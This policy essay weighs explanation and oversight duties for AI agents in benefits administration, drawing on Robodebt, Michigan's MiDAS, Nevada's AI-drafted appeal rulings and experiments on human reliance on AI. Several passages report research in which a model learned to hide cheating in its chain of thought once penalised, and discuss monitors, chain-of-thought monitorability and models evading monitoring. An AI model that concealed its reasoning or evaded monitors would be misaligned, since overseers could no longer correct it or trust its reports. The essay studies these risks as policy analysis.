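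By the court's figures, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts based on averaging from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney, citing the later Royal Commission, gives 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, which took the total cost above A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, a harm that an expected-loss calculation in dollars would have left out.

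Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. Carney reports that only about one debt in 2,000 reached full review by a tribunal. Some tribunal members ruled against averaging, but the department did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that not appealing shielded the department from bad publicity. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-instance rulings that reach significant legal conclusions, so that a pattern of losses would be visible.

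If each letter had said "We divided your yearly income by 26," any casual worker could have disputed it, and the error might have been exposed sooner. But officials kept the scheme's workings secret, and Carney notes that even the lawyers who challenged it in court did not know the details. An agency that gives only a brief explanation because each debt is small can hide a mistake that affects everyone.

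Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Its computer system, MiDAS, issued fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, many of them without human involvement. The state later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

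| How the state reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received more money than they were entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. The state had still labeled them as frauds, and it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

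Averaging caused many of the errors here too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes 14,454 cases involving staff. The agency overturned 6,872 of them, and in 72% of those it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Staff involvement had not prevented the error, presumably because staff used the same averaged figures.

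Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. For each week, she reported half the amount on her payslip. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and when the figures did not match, MiDAS recorded fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

### One serious result from many minor steps

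Aggregation can also happen within one person's case. An AI agent could leave a claimant without income through a series of actions that each look clerical:

1. It asks for a payslip and sets a deadline of seven days.
2. It marks the payslip as late.
3. It changes the claimant's status to "not cooperating".
4. It holds the next payment until she replies.
5. It closes the file after 60 days without a reply.

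If the agency rates each action separately, only the fourth might need an explanation, and "We are waiting for your payslip" would seem good enough. Nobody would have to explain why she lost her benefits altogether. According to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), the difficulty is that no single person controls every link in such a chain, and an agent can finish the chain before anyone intervenes.

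American environmental law has long dealt with a similar problem. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. They often start with a short assessment of whether the effects are significant enough to need a full study. A developer who wants to avoid the full study has an incentive to divide a large project into several small ones.

Between 2010 and 2011, a gas company applied to upgrade about 200 miles of continuous pipeline as four separate projects (Hunton, *DC Circuit Invalidates FERC Approval of Natural Gas Pipeline*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission assessed the third project alone and found no significant impact. At the time, the first was already under construction and applications for the other two were pending (Duane Morris). In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held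 that the Commission had to consider all four together because they were "physically, functionally, and financially connected and interdependent" and overlapped in time.

The regulation behind that ruling no longer exists. The government withdrew its general rules on environmental review in 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026, according to Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026). A 2025 Supreme Court decision also made judges more deferential to agencies' environmental reviews. One appeals court has since said that this deference applies even more strongly to short assessments, because the law requires less analysis in them. That precedent is worrying for AI rules because agencies use the short assessment to decide whether a fuller review is needed.

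The test in the pipeline case is still a useful model. The agent's five steps concern the same claimant and the same payslip, they happen within a few months, and the later ones make no sense without the earlier ones. An agency should therefore rate them by their foreseeable consequences, but it needs a limit on which consequences count. A payslip request could contribute to an eviction, a divorce and a child's change of school, and counting all of these would put every request in the top tier. Counting only consequences that the agency itself controls, such as ending a payment or referring someone for prosecution, would keep the assessment manageable.

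A running total would help with chains of actions that nobody planned. The agency could add up the money its agent has withheld from each claimant and require a person to review the case before the total passes, say, $500. If the agent withholds $120 at a time, the first four deductions come to $480, and the fifth needs approval. Without the total, the agent could withhold $120 a month indefinitely without review.

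### Tasks that looked routine

Even a careful rating can be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of an internal test at OpenAI.

Unexpected harms can outnumber expected ones. Suppose an agency's AI agent carries out 2 million tasks a year that the agency rates as routine, and one in 10,000 has a serious effect. It also carries out 1,000 tasks rated as high-stakes, and one in 20 has a serious effect. The routine tasks will then cause 200 serious outcomes and the high-stakes tasks 50. If the agency saves the agent's reasoning only for high-stakes tasks, it will have no saved reasoning to examine for four out of five serious outcomes.

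The agency can't recover that reasoning later, because rerunning or questioning the model only produces new text. Guan and colleagues found that follow-up questions can make a model easier to monitor, so later questioning has some value if the agency still has the same model and file. A log of the agent's actions is also an incomplete substitute. Guan and colleagues found that, in practical settings, monitors that saw the chain of thought did better than those that saw only the actions.

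This is a strong argument for recording everything and letting the stakes determine only who reads the record and when. For the benefits agent, the arrangement might look like this:

| Action | Who reads the reasoning, and when |
| --- | --- |
| Reminder | Software scans it, and a person reads it after an alert or a complaint |
| Payslip request | An auditor reads a small random sample every month |
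| Stopped payment | A caseworker reads the main steps before the payment stops |
| Fraud referral | An official reads the whole record before making the referral |

If a reminder to 40,000 people turns out to contain the wrong deadline, the agency can open the log and treat the case as serious from then on. A mistake in the rating still delays the review, but it no longer destroys the evidence. The log must hold the full chain of thought, not a summary, and be stored where the agent can't edit it.

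Storing text is cheap. If the reasoning behind one decision takes up 20 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 words, the reasoning behind 400,000 decisions takes up 8 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Keeping 5 megabytes of bank statements and other documents with each decision raises the total to 2 terabytes, which would still fit on one hard drive. Agents that work for days produce far more data.

Reading the transcripts is the expensive part of reviewing an AI system's actions. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of AI services for the analysis and their experiments. Their data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. A complete archive would have been better, but it would have been harder to read.

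The privacy risks are more serious than the cost of storage. A full record of the benefits agent's work would contain claimants' bank transactions, the names of relatives who never applied for anything, and the model's passing guesses, such as that a claimant might be hiding a partner. An official would probably never have written such a guess down. A data breach could expose the record, curious staff could look through it, and a later government could search the records behind millions of harmless reminders for people to investigate.

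Encryption and a log of everyone who opens a file would reduce these risks. So would deleting records early, but problems can take years to investigate. Michigan did not finish reviewing its 2013 MiDAS fraud findings until August 2017, and Australia's Royal Commission reported eight years after Robodebt began. Deleting everything after two years would have destroyed much of the evidence in both cases. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the records of routine tasks after the time for complaints has passed, except for a random sample with names removed, and to stop all deletion once anyone raises a credible complaint about the whole system.

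### One decision or a rule for everyone?

Somebody also has to determine whether the agent is applying a general rule or deciding individual cases. Two cases about taxes in Denver established that distinction over a century ago, and American courts have made procedural rights depend on it ever since.

In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), landowners challenged a tax that the city had imposed to pay for paving the street beside their land. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, written objections were not enough because owners had to be allowed to support their objections with argument and proof.

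Seven years later, Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and a company that owned land there complained that nobody had heard its objections. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in it, and that their protection is "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished *Londoner* because it concerned a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

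A person can have fewer procedural rights when a decision affects more people, even though the total stakes are higher. This makes sense if voters can see the rule and object to it. Thousands of separate hearings about the same 40% increase would also be wasteful. But Holmes assumed that all the owners were in the same position, and noted that anyone whose property had been valued differently from the rest had already had a chance to appeal.

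Robodebt had features of both cases. Averaging was a general rule, but whether it gave the right answer depended on when each person had worked. The people affected needed a public debate about the method and a real chance to correct their own figures. The scheme's secrecy prevented that debate, and few people got a real chance to make corrections.

An agency could exploit the distinction between a general policy and individual decisions. If its AI agent starts counting gifts from relatives as income, the agency could call this a general policy when claimants ask for individual hearings, then call it 40,000 separate $10 decisions when someone asks how high the stakes are. The agency should have to choose one description and accept the duties that come with it. Caputo proposes a related safeguard, a "material-model-change trigger", which would specify when an update to an AI system changes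 the rule it applies and therefore requires a new public process.

### Who does the scoring?

The department that wants to use a system usually rates its stakes, as in Canada and the United States. A high rating brings delay, expense and scrutiny, so the people doing the rating have a reason to prefer a low one. According to Carney, Robodebt's planners expected savings of A$4 billion or more. A rating that required a person to check every debt would have threatened those savings.

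Officials can score a system's stakes too low without being dishonest. The judge in *Prygodicz* found little evidence that ministers and officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually prefer a "stuff up" to a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission later revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme. But even an honest official could have underrated its stakes, because asking people to confirm their past income sounds harmless.

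Carney adds that officials may misjudge what a loss means to the people who suffer it. An accusation of cheating, or a debt of any size, may hurt a very poor person more than a better-off official would expect. Asking claimants and the groups that represent them to comment on a rating would help, but they can do so only if the agency publishes the rating and the figures behind it.

An outside body could also check the ratings. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider one with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. A cheaper safeguard would raise a rating automatically when the results look bad. In Michigan, judges reversed or changed 41% of the unemployment agency decisions they reviewed in the year to September 2016. People who appeal aren't typical, and hearings often bring out new facts, but a figure that high should trigger a closer look at any system with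 a low rating.

Appeals would be a poor way to detect errors in a scheme like Robodebt, in which hardly anyone reached a tribunal. An agency would also need to check a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody had challenged. Caputo points out that one evaluation of a system can often serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. A $200,000 audit would add 50 cents to each of 400,000 decisions worth $40, while the same audit of a single $50,000 decision would cost four times what the decision was worth.

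## What does more transparency achieve, and what does it cost?

Once a benefits agency knows which of its AI agent's decisions have high stakes, it can require fuller explanations for them. The explanations prevent harm only if someone reads them and notices when the agent is wrong. In experiments, explanations often just make people more willing to accept an answer.

### Explanations that persuade

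In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people and AI make better decisions together. Some of the 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, while others answered questions from a law school entrance exam. In most groups, an AI recommended an answer and showed how confident it was. Some groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

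The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but usually with an AI that was much more accurate than its users. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87%.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%, not a significant difference. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The exam questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, explanations helped people reject wrong answers, possibly because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

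### Explanations that make checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

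On easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the hardest mazes, it reduced this overreliance by an estimated 1.74 units in the researchers' statistical model (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76; the units are not percentage points). A written route with the same information, such as "left, up, right", did not help. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

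For the benefits agent, the equivalent of the highlighted route would be the bank statement with the sister's $900 marked, next to the rule on wages. Three paragraphs about the claimant's income would be closer to the written route. But many benefits decisions, unlike a maze, have no single correct answer.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

Language models can write a convincing explanation for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people a fictional AI's answers to difficult factual questions. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

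| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, while sources helped them tell the two apart, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Agreement with wrong answers also fell, from 83.3% to 69.7%, when explanations contradicted themselves.

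An explanation that only persuades can still improve accuracy if the AI is usually right. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people responded as they did in the experiment, they would get 72% of the questions right with explanations, 69% with sources and 63% with neither. But someone who accepted every answer would get 90% right. If the person is there to catch the AI's errors, average accuracy is a poor measure of whether explanations work.

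*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng et al., 2025) tested whether readers notice faults in a chain of thought. Each of 800 participants read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had added an error to most of the texts. Readers reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that had none. A confident tone reduced the odds of their reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but did not change how much they said they trusted the model.

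The result for missing steps is the most worrying, because chains of thought often leave out a factor that changed the answer, and that omission is even harder to notice than a skipped step.

The format of the reasoning also affects how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and asked them to find planted errors. With a plain step-by-step chain of thought, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct texts. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct texts.

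These differences may be partly due to chance. Another format also showed a single chain of thought, but with a note of how often repeated attempts had agreed with it. Participants located only 73.2% of the errors in that format. The note may have reassured them, but it is hard to know with so few participants. The texts averaged fewer than four steps, so the study provides little evidence about how well people find errors in thousands of words. Still, it suggests that an agency should test its explanations on caseworkers instead of asking which ones they like.

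### Do people check more carefully when the stakes are higher?

None of the experiments by Bansal, Kim, Park, Lim and their colleagues varied the stakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues did so in one of their maze experiments by paying 114 participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more, by an estimated 0.93 units (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46).

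Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. His 52 participants looked for a fictional bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. An AI gave advice on 40 pictures and was wrong about 12. One group learned that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other learned that it was life-threatening and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The second group took longer over each decision (d = 0.44, a medium effect), but they also accepted more of the AI's wrong advice (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect) and were no more accurate overall.

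The tasks may explain the difference. Anyone who makes the effort can trace a route through a maze, so people check better when the reward is larger. Johnson's participants had to judge ambiguous symptoms without any explanation of the AI's advice, and looking for longer may only have made them less sure of themselves. However, both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the stakes may not have felt very different. The stakes in both experiments were also the participants' own small earnings, so an official deciding whether someone else loses their income may behave differently.

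### Does having to justify a decision improve it?

Having to give reasons is also supposed to make decision-makers more careful, partly because, as Wasserman Rozen et al. point out, they care about their reputation and their colleagues' approval. Psychologists have found that this pressure makes people more careful only under certain conditions.

In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, participants read evidence about a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. The evidence they read first usually influenced them too much. This bias disappeared when they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not when they learned this only after reading.

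*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of this research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), concluded that people think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. People who know the audience's opinion tend to adopt it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence. Accountability can even make some biases worse, such as giving weight to irrelevant details, because people try to use all the information in front of them.

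A later experiment complicates the advice to focus on process. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) followed more than a thousand forecasters for ten months. Those held accountable for the accuracy of their predictions did better than those held accountable for their methods, although the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge. Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but a caseworker who wrongly stops a payment may never find out unless the claimant appeals or someone rechecks the file.

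A caseworker who writes reasons for a manager known to want savings may just get better at justifying cuts. Caseworkers have more reason to be careful if they know from the start that an independent reviewer may examine any file. Timing also matters for a language model, because reasons it writes after its answer cannot improve that answer.

### Three years to change one number

In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered its annual limit on fine particles in the air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The change took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Caputo uses it as an example of the "scrutability tax", his term for the delay, expense and defensive paperwork that build up as agencies try to make their decisions reviewable.

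Agencies have a good reason to write so much. In *State Farm*, the airbag case, the government lost because it had not considered an obvious alternative. An agency that expects a lawsuit will therefore try to answer every serious objection, and opponents have an incentive to raise as many as they can.

Delay can do far more harm than the expense of writing an explanation. The EPA estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, so delaying such a rule by a year could lead to many deaths. But the three years also included scientific review and political decisions, and nobody knows how much sooner the agency would have finished with a shorter explanation. The comments may also have improved the rule.

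Scholars disagree about whether these duties slow rulemaking in general. Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that court review and other requirements had "ossified" rulemaking, making agencies reluctant to start new rules or revise old ones. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in a 2012 study of the US Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 and found little sign of a serious problem. The department kept issuing many rules, most of them fairly quickly. Richard Pierce replied that most of those rules were minor, while the heaviest burdens fall on important and controversial ones.

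Both sides could be right about the rules they have in mind. If Pierce is right about major rules, the burden of explanation is greatest when the stakes are highest, which is also when delaying a good decision does the most harm. But major rules also take longer because they are harder, so their slowness alone does not show that the duty to explain slows them down.

### The price of readable reasoning

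AI developers may also have to accept extra computation or lower performance to keep a model's reasoning readable. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI call this the monitorability tax. They found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger model that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computation to get the same result because it writes more.

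Suppose, using invented prices, that the larger model costs 2 cents per benefits claim and the smaller one 5 cents. For 400,000 claims a year, the smaller model would cost an extra $12,000. If a wrongly stopped payment costs a claimant $3,000, preventing four such errors a year would offset that expense. At the same rate, a company that handles a billion requests a day would pay an extra $30 million a day, and a competitor without that expense could charge less.

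Keeping a model's reasoning transparent can also mean missing improvements in training. In an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, penalising suspicious reasoning at first made the model behave better, but the model later learned to hide its cheating. A developer that never trains on the chain of thought avoids that danger but gives up the early gains.

Whether the tax is justified depends on how much more readable the reasoning becomes. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose a fairly easy way to track this, in which one model grades another's chain of thought on two measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The leading models they tested in 2025 scored highly on difficult problems.

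A text can have high coverage without being faithful. A text that cites the sister's $900 and the income limit may contain everything a reader needs to justify stopping the payment, even if the fraud allegation actually determined the decision. Emmons and colleagues recommend their method only alongside tests of whether a model can deliberately evade monitoring.

### What happened to Nevada's five-minute rulings?

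With AI, reasons take much less time to write. In 2024, Nevada's employment department had more than 10,000 outstanding unemployment appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Google was to supply a system meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Fortune (2024) reported that the state had signed a $1 million contract, and that critics feared officials would give cases only a cursory look.

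The launch took much longer than planned. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, published in March 2026, reports that the system had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents in a case. The department's director said staff had fixed both problems. By then the project's total cost had reached $2.6 million, and the backlog had subsided. The system was due to start within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in the same outlet, says it is now in use. Claimants can't opt out and may not know that AI drafted their ruling.

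The promised time saving has also shrunk. The department now says that writing a ruling without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The AI takes 5 minutes, and a human check adds 10 to 30. A case that used to take three hours would therefore take at most 35 minutes, but one that used to take 10 minutes would take at least 15.

The contract requires the AI's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, though the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 wrong drafts, and referees would have to catch 800 of them to get the final error rate down to 2%. If they caught only 39%, the rate at which Park and colleagues' readers noticed missing steps, 610 wrong rulings would go out. Referees should do better because they know the law and hold the hearings, but they also have many more cases to get through than someone in an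 experiment.

Nevada's procedure gives referees a reason to agree with the AI. According to a description that Pasquale quotes, whenever a referee revises the AI's draft instead of signing it, the department investigates the discrepancy. These investigations are a sensible way to find faults in the software, but they make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing.

Writing a ruling themselves also helps referees catch mistakes. A referee may decide that a worker quit without good cause, then find while writing that the evidence doesn't support it. If the draft already contains a fluent paragraph on this, the referee can sign without noticing the problem. Pasquale notes that staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Those mistakes were easy to verify once someone looked. A plausible but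 wrong account of why a witness seemed dishonest would be much harder to detect, and a court would usually defer to it.

Nevada could ask referees to record a provisional decision and its main reason before they see the AI's draft. This would take a minute or two, and Tetlock's evidence suggests it would work best if referees knew beforehand that someone might compare the provisional decision with the final ruling. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures that force people to think first led them to accept less of an AI's wrong advice but also less of its correct advice. The state could also publish how often referees change the drafts. A rate far below the AI's known error rate would suggest that referees were signing drafts without checking them.

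### When is more explanation worth the cost?

A $15 explanation pays for itself if it prevents one $3,000 error in every 200 cases. If 10% of the benefits agent's proposed decisions are wrong, 200 cases contain 20 errors, so caseworkers who read the explanations must catch one more error than they would without them, or 5% of the total. If an error does $30,000 of harm, catching an additional 0.5% of errors is enough.

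This is the best argument for requiring more explanation as the stakes rise, but it assumes that the explanation helps. Higher stakes increase the effect of an explanation whether it helps or harms. If it makes the caseworker more trusting, so that she catches 5% fewer errors, the average harm per decision is $15 when an error costs $3,000 and $150 when an error costs $30,000.

The experiments suggest that extra explanation is most likely to help when the reader can check it against something else, such as a bank statement, with less effort than redoing the task. The reader also needs time to check it and the power to change the result. Some of these conditions become more common as the stakes rise. Someone facing prosecution is more likely to have a lawyer than someone who has lost $10, and a lawyer can make good use of a detailed file.

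Other conditions may become rarer as decisions become more serious. A fraud referral can depend on whether the claimant meant to deceive, which is harder to verify than the sum of three deposits. Urgent decisions leave less time for reading, and delay does more harm. An agency therefore can't assume that a longer explanation will work better for a more serious decision. It could find out by planting errors in test files and comparing how many its caseworkers catch with short and long explanations.

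## Would something other than fuller explanations protect people better?

If an agency tests its explanations and finds that longer ones don't help caseworkers catch more of the AI agent's errors, it still has to protect the claimant whose $1,200 a month is at risk. Critics of explanation would instead put the effort into a simpler model, better testing, a human decision-maker or an outside audit.

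### Use a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should not depend on a black box at all. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, so people can see how it reaches a result.

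Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the black box perfectly, the agency could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases misdescribes the black box in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation can also predict a model's results without using the same factors. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model of COMPAS that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so ProPublica's model did not show what COMPAS calculates.

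Her alternative is a set of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. They also leave less room for typing mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

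CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes this quantity as small as possible:

> share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

A readable rule can still be unfair. Many people would object to using the fact that a man is 19 to predict that he will be arrested, but they and the judge would at least know what to object to.

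Rudin suggests a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both versions would regulate the choice of model in high-stakes decisions without requiring longer explanations. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also defends treating high-stakes decisions differently, on the grounds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising.

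Part of this advice is easy to apply to the stopped payment. Ordinary software can add up deposits and compare them with the income limit, and anyone can read the rule it applies. If the agency needs a language model at all, it is for the earlier step of deciding whether the sister's $900 was wages, a gift or a loan.

### Does this work for language models?

Rudin's case is strongest for structured data with meaningful categories, such as age and number of offences. On such data, she says, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. When she helped predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

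A claimant's letter about a family loan is unstructured text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models as still generally black boxes. Rudin's proposed ban would not stop an agency from using a language model to read such letters if no interpretable model could read them equally well.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an attempt by the company Guide Labs to build an inherently interpretable language model. Steerling-8B has an extra layer of concepts near its output. The model's score for each possible next word is the sum of the contributions from these concepts and a remainder, so a reader can see exactly how much each concept added. Some concepts have human labels, while others are features the model learned without labels. The extra layer slightly reduced performance, and the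 reduction did not grow as training compute increased a thousandfold.

Steerling-8B is still much weaker than the best models of similar size it was compared with. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 27.9% for Meta's older Llama 2 7B and 55.4% for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. The interpretable design may explain little of this gap, because the comparison models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. But an agency that chose Steerling-8B today would still have to accept its lower accuracy.

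The concept scores also don't give a legal reason. They might show that "family" and "income" made the word "wages" more likely, but not which rule makes a sister's transfer count as wages.

A more practical approach is to have a language model write the rules instead of deciding the cases. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes decision rules as code and statistical tests filter them. People can trace each prediction to rules they can read. A benefits agency could have a model draft the rule "count a transfer as wages only if it comes from a registered employer". Officials would approve the rule, and ordinary software would apply it to everyone. The $900 would not count, and the claimant could check this herself. The rule would miss an employer who paid wages through a relative's account, so some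 cases would still need judgement.

The fraud referral is harder because it depends on what the claimant knew and intended. An interpretable score could predict which files investigators usually pursue, but even a clear score describes people with similar files and is not evidence that this claimant lied.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, against critics such as Rudin, that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a black-box model, use it more accurately and justify their decisions. Rudin's logical argument also applies less well to counterfactual explanations, which can be true of a single case without describing the rest of the model.

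### Is proven accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine already relies on decisions nobody can fully explain. *"Just" accuracy?* quotes him as saying that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common there, and says that he values proven accuracy most. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A persuasive theory can also do harm. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

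Suppose a readable model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a black box finds 94. Choosing the readable model means missing four more cancers. Rudin's ban would allow the black box here because the readable model performs worse. So she and London disagree more about how often real gaps in accuracy exist than about what to do when there is one.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* calls the two sides the "Validation View" and the "Explanation View". It predicts that doctors and patients will need more explanation while a tool is new. A benefits agency could apply this idea by having caseworkers examine the agent's reasons closely for the first few months after an update, then relying more on its measured error rate.

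London's argument is strong in the case of the stopped payment. If 4% of caseworkers' stops are mistakes but only 1% of the agent's are, the agent would spare 300 people for every 10,000 payments stopped. An agency that rejected it for being opaque would harm those people. But 100 people would still lose their money by mistake, and the agent's low error rate would not help any of them work out what to dispute.

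The comparison with medicine also has limits. Patients and doctors usually want the same result, while an agency can save money by wrongly denying benefits. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A benefits decision is more like allocating those resources than making a diagnosis.

Accuracy is also much harder to establish for fraud referrals than for cancer diagnoses, which a biopsy can confirm. Courts only try people who were referred, so convictions can't be used to judge accuracy for the rest. The agency would need investigators to examine a random sample of files without seeing the agent's opinion, and they might still disagree about whether a claimant meant to deceive.

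*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that people don't need to see inside a model when they can check its output independently, and that seeing inside is not enough when nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. The total of three deposits is easy to check, but a judgement that a claimant sounded dishonest is not, and neither an accuracy figure nor a view inside the model would offer much reassurance about that judgement.

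### Should AI meet the same standard as a person?

Some European legal scholars think that administrative law already sets the right standard for AI, because it requires an official to connect the facts to a legal rule. For example, Danish law compensates parents who stay at home to care for a seriously ill child. A parent whose claim fails needs to know why the illness does not count as serious, which they couldn't learn from a diagram of a neural network.

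These scholars propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A caseworker and an AI system each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official picks the more convincing draft without knowing who wrote it. The agency stays responsible for the decision, and the claimant gets reasons at least as good as a person's.

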